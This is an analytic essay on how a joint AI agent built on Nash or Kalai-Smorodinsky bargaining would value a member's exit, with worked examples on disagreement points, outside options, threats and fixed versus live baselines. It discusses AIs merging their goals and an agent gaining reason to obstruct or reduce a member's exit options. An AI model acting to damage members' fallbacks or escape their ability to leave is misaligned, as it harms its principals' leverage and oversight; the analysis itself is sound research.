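# How a merged AI agent values a member's exit under Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining

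## Bargaining solutions and a joint agent built on one

In game theory, a bargaining solution is a rule for picking one outcome when two or more parties could all gain by cooperating but want to divide the gain differently. The two best-known are the Nash solution (1950) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (1975). Both measure each party's gain relative to what that party would get without a deal.

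Several AI systems, or the people, firms or states behind them, might merge into a joint agent that acts for all of them. Its members are the parties whose utility counts in its objective. A bargaining solution is an obvious candidate for that objective because it is designed to balance parties who want different things. The objective measures each member's gain relative to what that member would get alone, which is also what the member would get by leaving. How does the joint agent value a member's departure, and could it have a reason to make departure worse?

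### Utility has no natural zero or unit

Utility is a number for how strongly a party prefers an outcome. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived it from choices between "anticipations", his term for states of expectation about the future. In his example, a Mr. Smith might be certain of getting a new Buick tomorrow, or might know that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If Mr. Smith can rank any two anticipations, his rankings are consistent and continuous, and he doesn't mind swapping part of a gamble for something he likes equally well, then numbers can represent his preferences so that the utility of a gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

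A person's preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of their utility scale. If u represents those preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature with different zeros and different degrees. So a utility of 55 means nothing by itself, and comparing one party's 55 with another's 45 is meaningless unless the two share a unit such as money.

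Nash set the zero of each party's utility scale at the outcome in which the parties do not cooperate. This baseline turns arbitrary numbers into gains, so it is part of the problem before any question of fairness comes up. He left the unit free, and his solution gives the same outcome whatever unit each party uses.

### The bargaining problem and the Nash solution

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the parties could reach together, including by lottery. The disagreement point lists a baseline payoff for each party, and a party's surplus is its payoff minus this disagreement payoff. Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex, which lotteries guarantee because a lottery between two outcomes can reach any point on the line between them. He also assumed that the set is compact, meaning that it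 is bounded and includes its edge, so that a best point exists. The Pareto frontier is the part of the edge where no party can gain without another losing.

Nash idealizes the bargainers as highly rational, equal in bargaining skill, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumes that nothing one party does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being, so neither can damage the other's fallback. A joint agent that controls resources a departing member will depend on could damage that member's fallback.

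The Nash solution follows from four axioms:

1. Pareto efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for both parties than the chosen one.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same surplus.
3. Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of a party's utility does not change the real outcome.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes cease to be available but the chosen one remains, it stays the choice.

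Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the outcome with the largest Nash product, which is the parties' surpluses multiplied together. For two parties with payoffs u₁ and u₂ and disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, the product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Changing the unit of either party's payoffs multiplies every product by the same constant, so the rule still picks the same outcome.

To prove this, we take the outcome with the largest product of surpluses and choose each party's unit so that both surpluses there equal 1. No feasible outcome can then have surpluses that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance and otherwise kept the outcome (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. We can therefore enclose all feasible outcomes in a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line where the surpluses sum to 2. Within the square, efficiency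 and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the choice stays the same when we cut the square back to the original set.

Nash illustrated the rule with a swap between Bill and Jack, who value the same goods differently. The product of their surpluses is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On the values in Nash's table, Bill's holdings rise from 12, his disagreement payoff, to 24, and Jack's rise from 6, his disagreement payoff, to 11. The surpluses are therefore 12 and 5, and their product is 60 (own arithmetic). Bill's units and Jack's are not comparable, so the figures do not show that Bill gained more from the trade.

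### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The most disputed axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an option that nobody chooses can still seem relevant to what a party may fairly claim. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced this axiom with monotonicity, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and showed that these four axioms also lead to a unique solution for two parties. Monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows so that one party can get at least as much as before for every payoff the other might receive, the first party must not end up worse off.

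The Nash solution can break this condition. For example, suppose two parties with disagreement payoffs of zero can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery among these. The Nash solution gives each of them 75. If (100, 70) also becomes available, the second party can get at least as much as before for every payoff to the first. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so the second party's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party 75 in the original problem and about 76.9 in the enlarged one (own arithmetic).

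The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses each party's ideal payoff, which is the most that party could get while every other party still receives its disagreement payoff. The difference between a party's ideal payoff and its disagreement payoff is its greatest possible surplus. The solution gives every party the same fraction of its greatest possible surplus and makes that fraction as large as the feasible set allows. On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the point of ideal payoffs meets the Pareto frontier.

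The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant. If a party's utility numbers double, its surplus and its greatest possible surplus both double, so the ratio between them stays the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) incorrectly lists the solution as not scale invariant. The egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smallest surplus, does depend on the choice of units.

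### A running example

Two members, A and B, have 100 units to share, and each member's utility equals the number of units it gets. Alone, A would get 20 and B would get 10. These are their exit payoffs, meaning what they would actually get by leaving, and for now they are also the disagreement payoffs. (All figures in this example are own arithmetic.)

Cooperation is worth 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 units more than going separately. If A receives x, then B receives 100 − x, and the Nash product is (x − 20)(90 − x). It is largest halfway between 20 and 90, at x = 55. So A gets 55 and B gets 45, each with a surplus of 35, and the product is 1,225. Nash noted that, in general, when the parties can pay each other in money and utility is proportional to money, both end up with the same money profit.

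For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A's ideal payoff is 90, which is everything except the 10 that B would get alone. B's ideal payoff is 80. Each could gain at most 70 over what it would get alone, and giving each half of that gain uses all 100 units.

| | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoff | 20 | 10 |
| Ideal payoff | 90 | 80 |
| Greatest possible surplus | 70 | 70 |
| Payoff under either solution | 55 | 45 |
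| Surplus | 35 | 35 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two solutions agree here because the frontier is a straight line, but they can differ on a curved one. In Garrido-Merchán's example of a pie divided between a risk-neutral and a risk-averse party, the Nash solution gives them utilities of 0.667 and 0.577 respectively, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both 0.618.

### Where a joint agent comes from

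People who work on AI safety have discussed mergers between AIs since at least 2009. In the usual version, two AIs rewrite their utility functions into a single compromise function, in a way that each can verify, or they build a successor with that function and give it their resources. Humans cannot do anything quite like this, and proponents conclude that AIs may coordinate far more easily than people do. But an advanced AI may have no explicit utility function to merge, because its goals may be spread through a neural network and hard to isolate. The parties also have to agree on how much weight each one's goals get. A bargaining solution helps only with choosing the weights, since it takes the utility functions as given.

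The members can also be people or nations. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, modelled two parties deciding whether to build one machine to act for both, such as a couple buying a domestic robot or two nations considering whether to deploy a very powerful system together. If they cannot agree on what the machine should do, they fall back on separate machines that may compete with each other, which between nations could mean an arms race. That fallback serves as a disagreement point, although Critch did not use the Nash product to choose among agreements.

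In his model, the machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose between policies, so the set of achievable payoffs is convex. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities for some pair of nonnegative weights. This means the members can bargain over the weights once, and the machine can then maximize the sum.

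The weights change over time if the members hold different beliefs. Critch showed that an efficient machine must give increasing priority to the member whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has observed. Say A thought rain 80% likely and B thought it 40% likely. If it rains, the weight on A's utility doubles relative to B's (own arithmetic). In effect, the members have bet against each other. The shift depends on who predicted well, so a change in what a member could get elsewhere does not trigger it.

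A weighted sum has no baseline, so subtracting 20 from A's utility and 10 from B's would not change which policy scores highest. But a sum can leave ties. With equal weights, every division of the 100 units in the running example scores 100, so 55 and 45 ties with 100 and 0, and the members would have to add a rule for breaking ties. The Nash product does select 55 and 45, but only because it subtracts the baselines of 20 and 10 from the members' utilities before multiplying.

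Garrido-Merchán, who translates game theory into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), defines the disagreement point as the return each agent gets if cooperation fails. He calls it a fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". An unstated fallback still has a value, often zero, and that value affects the result. If the fallbacks were zero instead of 20 and 10, both solutions would divide the 100 units equally, and A would lose 5 units to B because of a default that perhaps nobody chose.

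### A rule used once and a rule used continuously

The members can use a bargaining solution once, to write the terms of the merger. A and B work out 55 and 45, instruct the agent to deliver those amounts, and no longer need the formula. Much of the applied work on AI and bargaining uses bargaining solutions this way. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) concerns AI intermediaries in settings such as supply contracts and legal disputes. The intermediary proposes a division, aiming for the Nash solution, and the parties accept or reject it. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), two travellers choose among joint plans that all improve on the shortest path each could take alone. Where one traveller's time improves only if the other's worsens, a bargaining solution determines the choice, and the paper compares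 four of them, including Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. The travellers can then follow the chosen plan without continuing to maximize a Nash product.

The other possibility is to make the formula the agent's continuing objective. Each time the joint agent acts, it picks whatever gives the largest Nash product, or the largest Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction, and the disagreement payoffs remain in its objective for as long as it runs. Engineers already do something similar on a small scale inside neural networks. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) deals with networks that contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only some of them for any given input. Borrowing a method from research on training one model for several tasks, it treats the experts as bargainers over how to change the network's parameters. The feasible set contains all changes up to a certain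 size, and the disagreement point is zero, meaning no change.

That case is harmless because an expert cannot leave the network and "no change" is worth the same whatever the system does. The same reasoning does not apply to a joint agent, because its members can leave and the value of leaving may depend on how the agent has behaved. No experiment with such an agent settles what it would do, so the argument has to rely on the formulas.

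The axioms also give less support to continuing use of the solution than to a single use. They select an outcome for a given feasible set and disagreement point. They do not rank disagreement points, so they give no reason to think a situation is better merely because its Nash product is higher. Two parties negotiating once can ignore this because their fallbacks are given, but an agent that acts for its members over many years may be able to change those fallbacks. Whether such a change affects the value of its objective depends on whether the members recorded the disagreement payoffs at the merger (a fixed baseline) or left the agent to read them from the world at each decision (a live baseline).

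## What counts as a member's payoff from leaving

Parties can fail to cooperate in several ways, and their payoffs may differ in each. The running example used exit payoffs of 20 and 10 as the disagreement payoffs, which seems natural because Nash set the zero of each party's utility at the outcome without cooperation. But if the designers put the wrong payoff into the formula, the joint agent will divide the gains differently from how the members would have, even if its calculations are correct.

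### Deadlock, departure, retaliation and the written record

Four different numbers could count as what a worker in a pay dispute gets without a deal. While she is on strike, the union's strike fund pays her 10 a day. She could quit and take another job that pays 40, or at most 25 if her old employer enforced a clause barring her from working for its rivals. And when she first took the job, she and the employer may have written down that she could earn 30 elsewhere.

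A member of a joint agent can have four kinds of payoff. Its deadlock payoff is what it gets while the members remain merged but cannot agree on what the agent should do. Its outside option is what it can get by leaving, for instance by running its own machine. Its payoff after retaliation is what remains of that option once the other members or the joint agent have responded to its departure. Its recorded payoff is the figure the members wrote down at the merger, which may have been wrong then and may be out of date now. The member's exit payoff is its outside option if nobody retaliates, and its payoff after retaliation otherwise.

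Economists have often treated these two payoffs as the same. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that models of wage negotiations commonly ignore timing and put the payoffs from leaving the negotiation into the Nash formula. For bargaining during a strike, they recommend using what each side receives while the strike lasts. In the example above, that is the 10 from the strike fund, not the 40 from the other job.

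### Subtracting an outside option or treating it as a floor

Suppose members A and B share 100 units. Deadlock pays both of them nothing. A can leave for 40, and B has nowhere to go. (All figures for this example are own arithmetic.)

If A's outside option of 40 is its disagreement payoff, the Nash product is (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is A's share. This is largest at x = 70, so A gets its 40 plus half of the remaining 60, and B gets 30. If the option is instead a participation constraint, meaning a floor below which A would leave, A's disagreement payoff is the deadlock payoff of zero. The Nash product is then x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. The floor has no effect because A gets more than 40.

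Suppose A and B share 100, and A would get 60 by leaving while B would get nothing. If these exit payoffs are subtracted from the total and the remaining 40 is split equally, A gets 80 and B gets 20. If A's exit payoff is instead treated as a floor, A gets 60 and B gets 40, because an equal split of the 100 would give A only 50 and A would do better by leaving.

| A's outside option | Payoffs if the option is subtracted (A, B) | Payoffs if the option is a floor (A, B) |
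|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| 60 | 80, 20 | 60, 40 |
| 80 | 90, 10 | 80, 20 |

If A's exit payoff is subtracted before the split, each extra unit of it raises A's share by half a unit. If it is only a floor, it has no effect until it reaches 50, after which each extra unit raises A's share by a full unit. In the running example, if deadlock paid nothing and the exit payoffs of 20 and 10 were only floors, the members would get 50 each instead of 55 and 45.

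The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also requires deciding whether A's option to leave limits B's ideal payoff. Suppose the disagreement payoffs are zero. If A's option doesn't limit B's ideal payoff, both ideal payoffs are 100, and equal fractions again give 50 each. If it does, B's ideal payoff is 60, because A would leave before accepting less than 40, and equal fractions of 100 and 60 give A 62.5 and B 37.5. The Nash solution avoids this problem because it satisfies the independence axiom, which Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped. Under that axiom, ruling out divisions other than the one the solution selects cannot change the result.

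### Why a threat to leave can be empty

The argument for a floor comes from models that describe the bargaining step by step. In Rubinstein's model, the best known of these, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something. If one rejects a proposal, it makes a counter-offer after a delay. Both are impatient, so a share is worth less to them the later they get it. If they are equally patient and each round is short, they agree immediately on a nearly equal split.

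Now suppose A can leave for 40 after refusing an offer, and threatens to go unless it gets 70. B can ignore the threat because it knows A can expect about 50 by staying and would lose about 10 by leaving. If A could leave for 60, its threat to reject anything less than 60 would be believable, and B would have to offer 60. B would have no reason to offer more, because 60 is enough to keep A.

Binmore and colleagues give the exact condition under which an outside option affects the responder's payoff. If a payoff loses a fraction 1 − δ of its value with each round of delay, the party that responds to the first offer gets δ/(1 + δ) of the total when neither side has a good option elsewhere. With δ = 0.99, that is 49.75 out of 100 (own arithmetic). The responder's outside option changes this payoff only if it is worth more, in which case the responder gets exactly what the option is worth.

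*Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) calls this the outside option principle. In its example, a graduate and an employer can produce one dollar together. The graduate could earn w elsewhere, and the employer could hire someone equally good at a higher wage, w′. The employer pays the graduate w if w is above 50 cents, w′ if w′ is below 50 cents, and 50 cents otherwise.

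The principle depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the model above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to keep it from leaving. Binmore and colleagues report that when a party can instead leave after the other refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, which differ in whether the parties believe a threat that an offer is final. They also note that Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options, though in a model that is not strictly comparable. If each party could make only one demand, with no way to resume talks, failure would leave each with its outside option, which would then be the right payoff to subtract.

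### Which payoff belongs in the Nash formula

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects the Nash formula to two versions of the alternating-offers model. The parties want to agree because they dislike waiting in the first version, and because the negotiations might break down in the second. As either motive becomes very weak, the outcome approaches a Nash solution. The two versions use different disagreement points, so an economist has to know why the parties want to settle before choosing the disagreement payoff to subtract in the Nash formula.

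The later survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein combines the two motives. Suppose an outside event ends the talks at rate λ and leaves a party with b, while that party discounts the future at rate ρ. If endless deadlock is worth zero, the party's disagreement payoff is

d = λb/(λ + ρ).

If delay is the only cost, λ is zero and the formula subtracts only the deadlock payoff. If the risk of breakdown matters far more than delay, d is close to b.

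Suppose an outside event that ended the merger would leave A with 40 and B with nothing, and the two are equally patient. If no such event can happen, A's disagreement payoff is zero and A gets 50. If λ equals ρ, the disagreement payoff is 20 and A gets 60. If breakdown is the only concern, it is 40 and A gets 70 (own arithmetic). The same outside payoff of 40 can therefore add anywhere from 0 to 20 to A's share. This is why a member's ability to choose to leave needs separate treatment from its exposure to an event that forces it to leave, even when both lead to the same outcome.

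The designers of a joint agent would have to ask what happens if its members cannot agree. If the agent idles until they do, the designers should measure each member's gain from an agreement by subtracting what that member gets while the agent idles. If it keeps following the last policy the members approved, the designers should subtract what that policy gives each member. If there is a real danger that the merger will collapse, what members would have after a collapse matters too. An option that a member could take at any time but doesn't want only sets a minimum for what an agreement must give that member.

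### When members can leave in groups

If the agent has three or more members, some may leave together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extended Nash's axioms to this case. In their model, every group smaller than the whole has a set of payoff combinations that it could secure without the others, which they call coalitional threats. A group blocks a proposed division if one of its threats would give each of its members more.

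Their theorem states that a solution satisfies their axioms if and only if it considers the divisions that no group blocks and picks whichever has the largest value of

(x₁ − d₁)^γ₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^γ₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^γₙ.

Here xᵢ is member i's payoff, dᵢ is its disagreement payoff and γᵢ is a positive weight. If the rule also treats members symmetrically, the weights are equal and the formula is the ordinary Nash product. The formula subtracts individual disagreement payoffs, so changing one of them changes the result even when every member gets far more than its disagreement payoff. Coalitional threats only rule out divisions and do not enter the formula, so a small change in a threat affects the result only if that threat was already limiting the choice.

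For example, if three members share 120 units and would get nothing in a deadlock, each gets 40. If A and B could leave together with 70 units, they could not both get more than 40, so the split would not change. If they could leave with 90, they could take 45 each, so the members would have to give them at least 90 in total. The solution would then be 45 each for A and B and 30 for the third member (own arithmetic). It's not clear how a formula could subtract the 90, since it belongs to A and B jointly and they could divide it in many ways.

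Most of the axioms are versions of Nash's, with an added continuity requirement. The new one is the expansion axiom. Suppose there are only two possible divisions, no group blocks either, and the solution allows the first. The axiom requires some way to scale up the members' payoffs, using the same factors in both divisions and leaving the threats unchanged, so that the solution still allows the first. Vohra and Ray consider this natural and weak, but their conclusion depends on it. They construct a different rule that builds the threats into the baseline and meets every axiom except this one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat threats only as constraints to anyone who finds the expansion axiom unconvincing.

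The theorem settles how to treat groups of two or more. For single members, Vohra and Ray distinguish between what someone gets by doing nothing and what they get by actively using an outside option, such as setting up a firm or accepting a job. If the two payoffs differ, the formula subtracts the payoff from doing nothing, and the outside option is a constraint like any other threat. If they are the same, the formula must still subtract that payoff, because otherwise the result would depend on where each person's utility scale has its zero.

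Vohra and Ray call the distinction between deadlock and departure a detail because their proof works either way. It is decisive for a joint agent with two members, because the only smaller groups are A alone and B alone. A gets 70 if deadlock and departure are the same thing and 50 if they are not. They are the same if the merger agreement dissolves the joint agent whenever the members fail to agree, since deadlock then gives A its 40 automatically. They differ if the agent keeps running during a dispute and A has to decide to leave.

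Vohra and Ray also draw the ethical conclusion that a group should move as close as possible to equal total payoffs, and depart from equality only when someone would otherwise leave. This differs from the Nash solution, which people often read as a principle that the parties should each take what they could get alone and then split the rest. Applied economists haven't settled on either approach; according to Vohra and Ray, some models of bargaining between firms subtract outside options and others treat them as constraints.

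### Evidence from bargaining experiments and wages

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested two predictions about how outside options affect a deal. The conventional one, often called split-the-difference, subtracts the outside options and divides what remains. Under the other, deal-me-out, an option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. Deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference.

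Later experiments, in which people bargained without a set procedure, had more mixed results. Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average, but the most common agreement was an equal split. Some people accepted equal splits that gave them less than they would have got without an agreement, which neither rule allows.

Wages provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If workers and employers split the gains as the Nash solution predicts, with the value of unemployment subtracted as the worker's fallback, then higher unemployment benefits improve that fallback and should raise wages even for people who keep their jobs. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* by measuring how wages responded to four large reforms of benefit levels in Austria.

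For each additional dollar of unemployment benefits, wages rose by less than one cent, and the data ruled out a rise of more than three cents. The widely used Nash model predicts a rise of 24 to 48 cents. Jäger and colleagues found the same lack of response among workers with low wages and a high risk of long unemployment, for whom benefits should matter most, and among people who had changed jobs or had recently been unemployed.

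Talamàs takes this as a sign that unemployment is not a credible outside option in wage bargaining. A worker whose job pays well above the benefit would not quit to collect it, so a somewhat higher benefit doesn't strengthen her position. This fits treating the outside option as a floor on her payoff. But wages would also stay the same if employers set them and workers could only accept or refuse. The Austrian results are strong evidence against subtracting unemployment benefits in a wage model, but only weak evidence for any particular alternative.

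A joint agent will subtract whatever its designers tell it to subtract, so evidence about how people bargain cannot predict its behaviour. That evidence is relevant if the members want the agent to reproduce the deal they would have negotiated themselves, because it suggests that subtracting every member's outside option may not produce that deal.

### An exit payoff depends on what others do

So far we have taken A's 40 as given. In practice, a member that leaves may join someone else, and its payoff there depends on another negotiation. Talamàs describes a restaurant trade in which a chef and a maître d' can earn 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître d' 60, and a cook and a manager 50. When agents can easily wait for another partner, chefs and maîtres d' split their 100 equally. A manager who wants to work with a chef must therefore offer the chef 50 and keeps 30. A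 cook who wants to work with a manager must offer the manager 30 and keeps 20.

If chefs and maîtres d' became able to earn 110 together, each would get 55. A manager working with a chef would then keep only 25, so a cook and a manager would split their 50 equally, and the cook's pay would rise from 20 to 25 (own arithmetic). The cook would gain because the manager's option had become worse, even though nothing about cooks or managers had changed. A member's departure can also change what the remaining members do. In Vohra and Ray's example of three countries controlling pollution, a country's payoff from leaving depends on whether the other two keep cooperating.

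The other side may also retaliate. Nash modeled this in 1953, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe the model in their survey. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These commitments determine the disagreement point from which the parties then bargain. Nash showed that this game has an equilibrium and that all of its equilibria lead to the same agreement. The threats affect who gets what even if the parties never carry them out.

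In the earlier example, A has an outside option of 40 and B has nothing. If the members use these as their disagreement payoffs, A gets 70 and B gets 30. Now suppose B commits to obstructing A if A leaves, which would reduce A's payoff from leaving to 10 and B's to −5. With these as the disagreement payoffs, the Nash solution gives A 57.5 and B 42.5 (own arithmetic). B gains 12.5 units from the threat, even though carrying it out would leave B worse off. As the survey stresses, this works only if B is bound to do what it threatened.

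Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that the disagreement point is incomplete as a concept because what happens in the talks can change what a party gets without a deal. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat it as a constant. In his example, someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation. The other person could go home, or could go to the police and have the threatener arrested. So the threatener's payoff without a deal depends on how they behaved during the negotiation.

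Critch concludes that a fallback is constant only if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people, that protection comes from their home and from norms against attacking them there or interfering with what they do. He generalizes this to the boundaries of living systems, such as cell membranes, fences, firewalls and national borders. To identify a party's fallback, he suggests looking first for a physical boundary it could withdraw behind, then for a social convention that protects it. If there is neither, he suggests asking whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing which positions they would occupy, to respect each other's boundaries.

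These sources of protection differ a lot in strength. A wall can stop even someone who doesn't respect it, whereas an agreement the parties would have made, but didn't, works only if they choose to honour it. Critch presents the idea as a research proposal and doesn't derive a bargaining solution from it, but his basic point doesn't depend on the details. If A's exit payoff of 40 depends on B leaving A's computers alone, it stays at 40 only as long as something stops both B and the joint agent from interfering.

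### Fixed and live baselines

Once exit payoffs can change, the choice between a fixed and a live baseline starts to matter. A fixed baseline keeps the numbers recorded at the merger, whereas the agent works out a live one afresh at each decision. If s stands for the state of the world at that moment, the two objectives are

fixed: (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), where d_A and d_B are constants,

live: (u_A − d_A(s))(u_B − d_B(s)), where the disagreement payoffs change with s.

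The same choice arises for the Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction, where the disagreement payoffs also affect the ideal payoffs.

Suppose the members choose to subtract exit payoffs, which are 40 for A and zero for B at the merger. The fixed and live baselines both give A 70 and B 30. Some years later, A's machines are obsolete and its exit payoff is only 20. The fixed baseline still gives 70 and 30, but the live one gives 60 and 40. If A's exit payoff had instead risen to 80, the live baseline would give 90 and 10. The fixed one would still give A 70, and A would leave unless the agent also had a participation constraint that raised A's share to 80 (own arithmetic).

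A fixed baseline preserves what the members believed at the merger, including their mistakes and any exaggerated claims of strength that the others accepted. A live baseline can correct such errors, but the agent has to estimate it, because nobody can observe what A would get by leaving while A is still a member. The estimate has to include how everyone would react to A's departure, including the joint agent itself, so the payoff the agent subtracts depends partly on its own future behavior.

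Members have to choose which payoff to use as well as whether it is fixed or live. They could record deadlock payoffs at the merger and have the agent use current exit payoffs only as floors, or they could have it subtract current exit payoffs at every decision.

### A merger that leaves nothing to return to

Some mergers would make exit impossible. In one proposal from an online forum on AI, two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI and build it in a place that both can monitor. They gradually transfer all their resources to it and then shut down, leaving it to pursue their combined goals. The proposer argued that neither AI would have to prove it was rational, because the two could design the process so that any deviation by one would help the other. Another participant objected that simultaneous shutdowns would be open to cheating, and the proposer replied that an AI could devise a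 very secure merging process.

In that discussion, the alternative to merging was war. The proposer expected the parties to estimate how a war would go and to give more weight to the goals of whichever party could do more damage. So they would bargain from payoffs that they estimated before the merger and that accounted for retaliation. Once the transfer begins, those estimates no longer match what either party could get.

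Suppose A could secure 40 units on its own, B could secure nothing, and A's exit payoff falls in proportion to the resources it transfers. After transferring three quarters of them, A could leave with only 10. A live baseline, which subtracts current exit payoffs, would then divide 100 units into 55 for A and 45 for B, and would give each 50 once the transfer was complete. A fixed baseline, which keeps the original exit payoffs, would still give A 70 and B 30 (own arithmetic). After the full transfer, A would depend entirely on the joint agent's design for the extra 20 units, because it would have no resources left to back a demand for them.

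After the shutdown, there is no longer a party that could leave. A's utility function still counts in the joint agent's objective, so we can ask how well A's goals would be met if the agent stopped pursuing them. If A wanted to preserve forests, for instance, its utility function would assign a value to a world in which the joint agent ignored forests. But that value depends on what the joint agent does with everything it controls, and A could not secure it by leaving. Designers who wanted a live baseline would have to choose that value, zero or something else.

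Members that are people or states would not shut down on leaving, but their exit payoff could be nearly as low. A state that had given a joint agent control of its army, industry and computers could still announce that it was leaving, but it would have few resources left. To keep a meaningful exit payoff, members would have to hold back some resources at the merger, such as a reserve that the joint agent cannot access.

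## How a member's exit payoff changes its share, and how members respond

A member that holds back a reserve has something to fall back on if it leaves. If the formula subtracts exit payoffs, the reserve also raises the member's share, even if the member never leaves. The members know this before they merge, so each has a reason to overstate its exit payoff, build it up, or threaten to lower another member's. Whether the joint agent has its own reason to change exit payoffs is a separate question. In what follows, exit payoffs are the disagreement payoffs unless stated otherwise.

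### How much a better exit is worth

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied how the best-known solutions respond when one party's disagreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same. He found that this party gets more, but that other parties may also gain.

On a curved frontier, a member need not gain half of any increase in its exit payoff, as it does on a straight one, and the amount depends on the solution. Take the pie from Garrido-Merchán's example. Member A is risk-neutral, so its utility equals its share x of the pie. Member B is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of what is left, √(1 − x). Both start with exit payoffs of zero, and then A's rises to 0.2. (All figures for this example are own arithmetic.)

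| | Payoffs when A's exit payoff is 0 (A, B) | Payoffs when A's exit payoff is 0.2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.733, 0.516 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.694, 0.553 |

If d is A's exit payoff, the Nash product is (x − d)√(1 − x). It is largest when x − d = 2(1 − x), so A gets d plus two thirds of the remaining pie. With d = 0.2, A gets 0.2 + 0.533 = 0.733.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each member the same fraction f of its greatest possible surplus. A's ideal payoff is 1, because B would accept anything above zero, and B's is √(1 − d), because A must get at least d. A's payoff is then d + (1 − d)f, which leaves B with √(1 − d) × √(1 − f). B's payoff must also equal f√(1 − d), so √(1 − f) = f and f is 0.618 whatever the value of d. A therefore gets d plus 61.8% of the remaining pie. Raising A's exit payoff by 0.2 raises its bargained payoff by 0.067 under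 the Nash solution and 0.076 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, compared with 0.1 if the frontier were straight.

A better exit payoff can also leave a member's share unchanged. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, distinguishes a weak version of Thomson's condition, under which a member whose exit payoff rises must not lose, from a strict version, under which it must gain. The Nash solution satisfies only the weak version. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also satisfies the strict one, provided that whenever one member gives something up, some other member can gain.

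The two solutions respond differently to exit payoffs when the frontier has a corner. Suppose again that two members can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery among these. With exit payoffs of zero, both solutions give each member 75. If A's exit payoff rises to 20, the Nash solution still gives each member 75, and A gains nothing until its exit payoff exceeds 50. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, any increase raises A's share, and an exit payoff of 20 gives A 77.6 and B 67.2 (own arithmetic). A member that must use resources to raise its exit payoff slightly would therefore have a reason to do so under Kalai-Smorodinsky but not under Nash.

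### Who else gains or loses

With two members on the Pareto frontier, A can gain only if B loses, but with three or more, C can gain along with A while B loses. Bossert (1994) reports in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* that this can happen under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions but not under the egalitarian solution, which gives every party the same surplus.

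Suppose a joint agent has 100 hours of computing time to divide between two projects. Each hour on the first is worth one unit to both A and C, and each hour on the second is worth one unit to B. If all exit payoffs are zero and the first project gets h hours, the Nash product is h × (100 − h) × h. This is largest at h = 66.7, so A and C get 66.7 units each and B gets 33.3. If A's exit payoff rises to 20, the product becomes (h − 20) × (100 − h) × h, which is largest at about 70.6. A and C now get 70.6 each and B gets 29.4 (own arithmetic). C gains nearly 4 units, although its own exit payoff hasn't changed, because it values the same project as A.

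C may even benefit from weakening itself to strengthen A. Suppose C's exit payoff is 5 and the others' are zero, which gives A and C 67.5 each. If C then gives A some equipment, lowering its own exit payoff to zero and raising A's to 20, both get 70.6 (own arithmetic). Economists call it a transfer paradox when a party gains by giving bargaining power to another, or loses by receiving it. Members with similar goals could exploit this by concentrating their resources in one of them before the merger.

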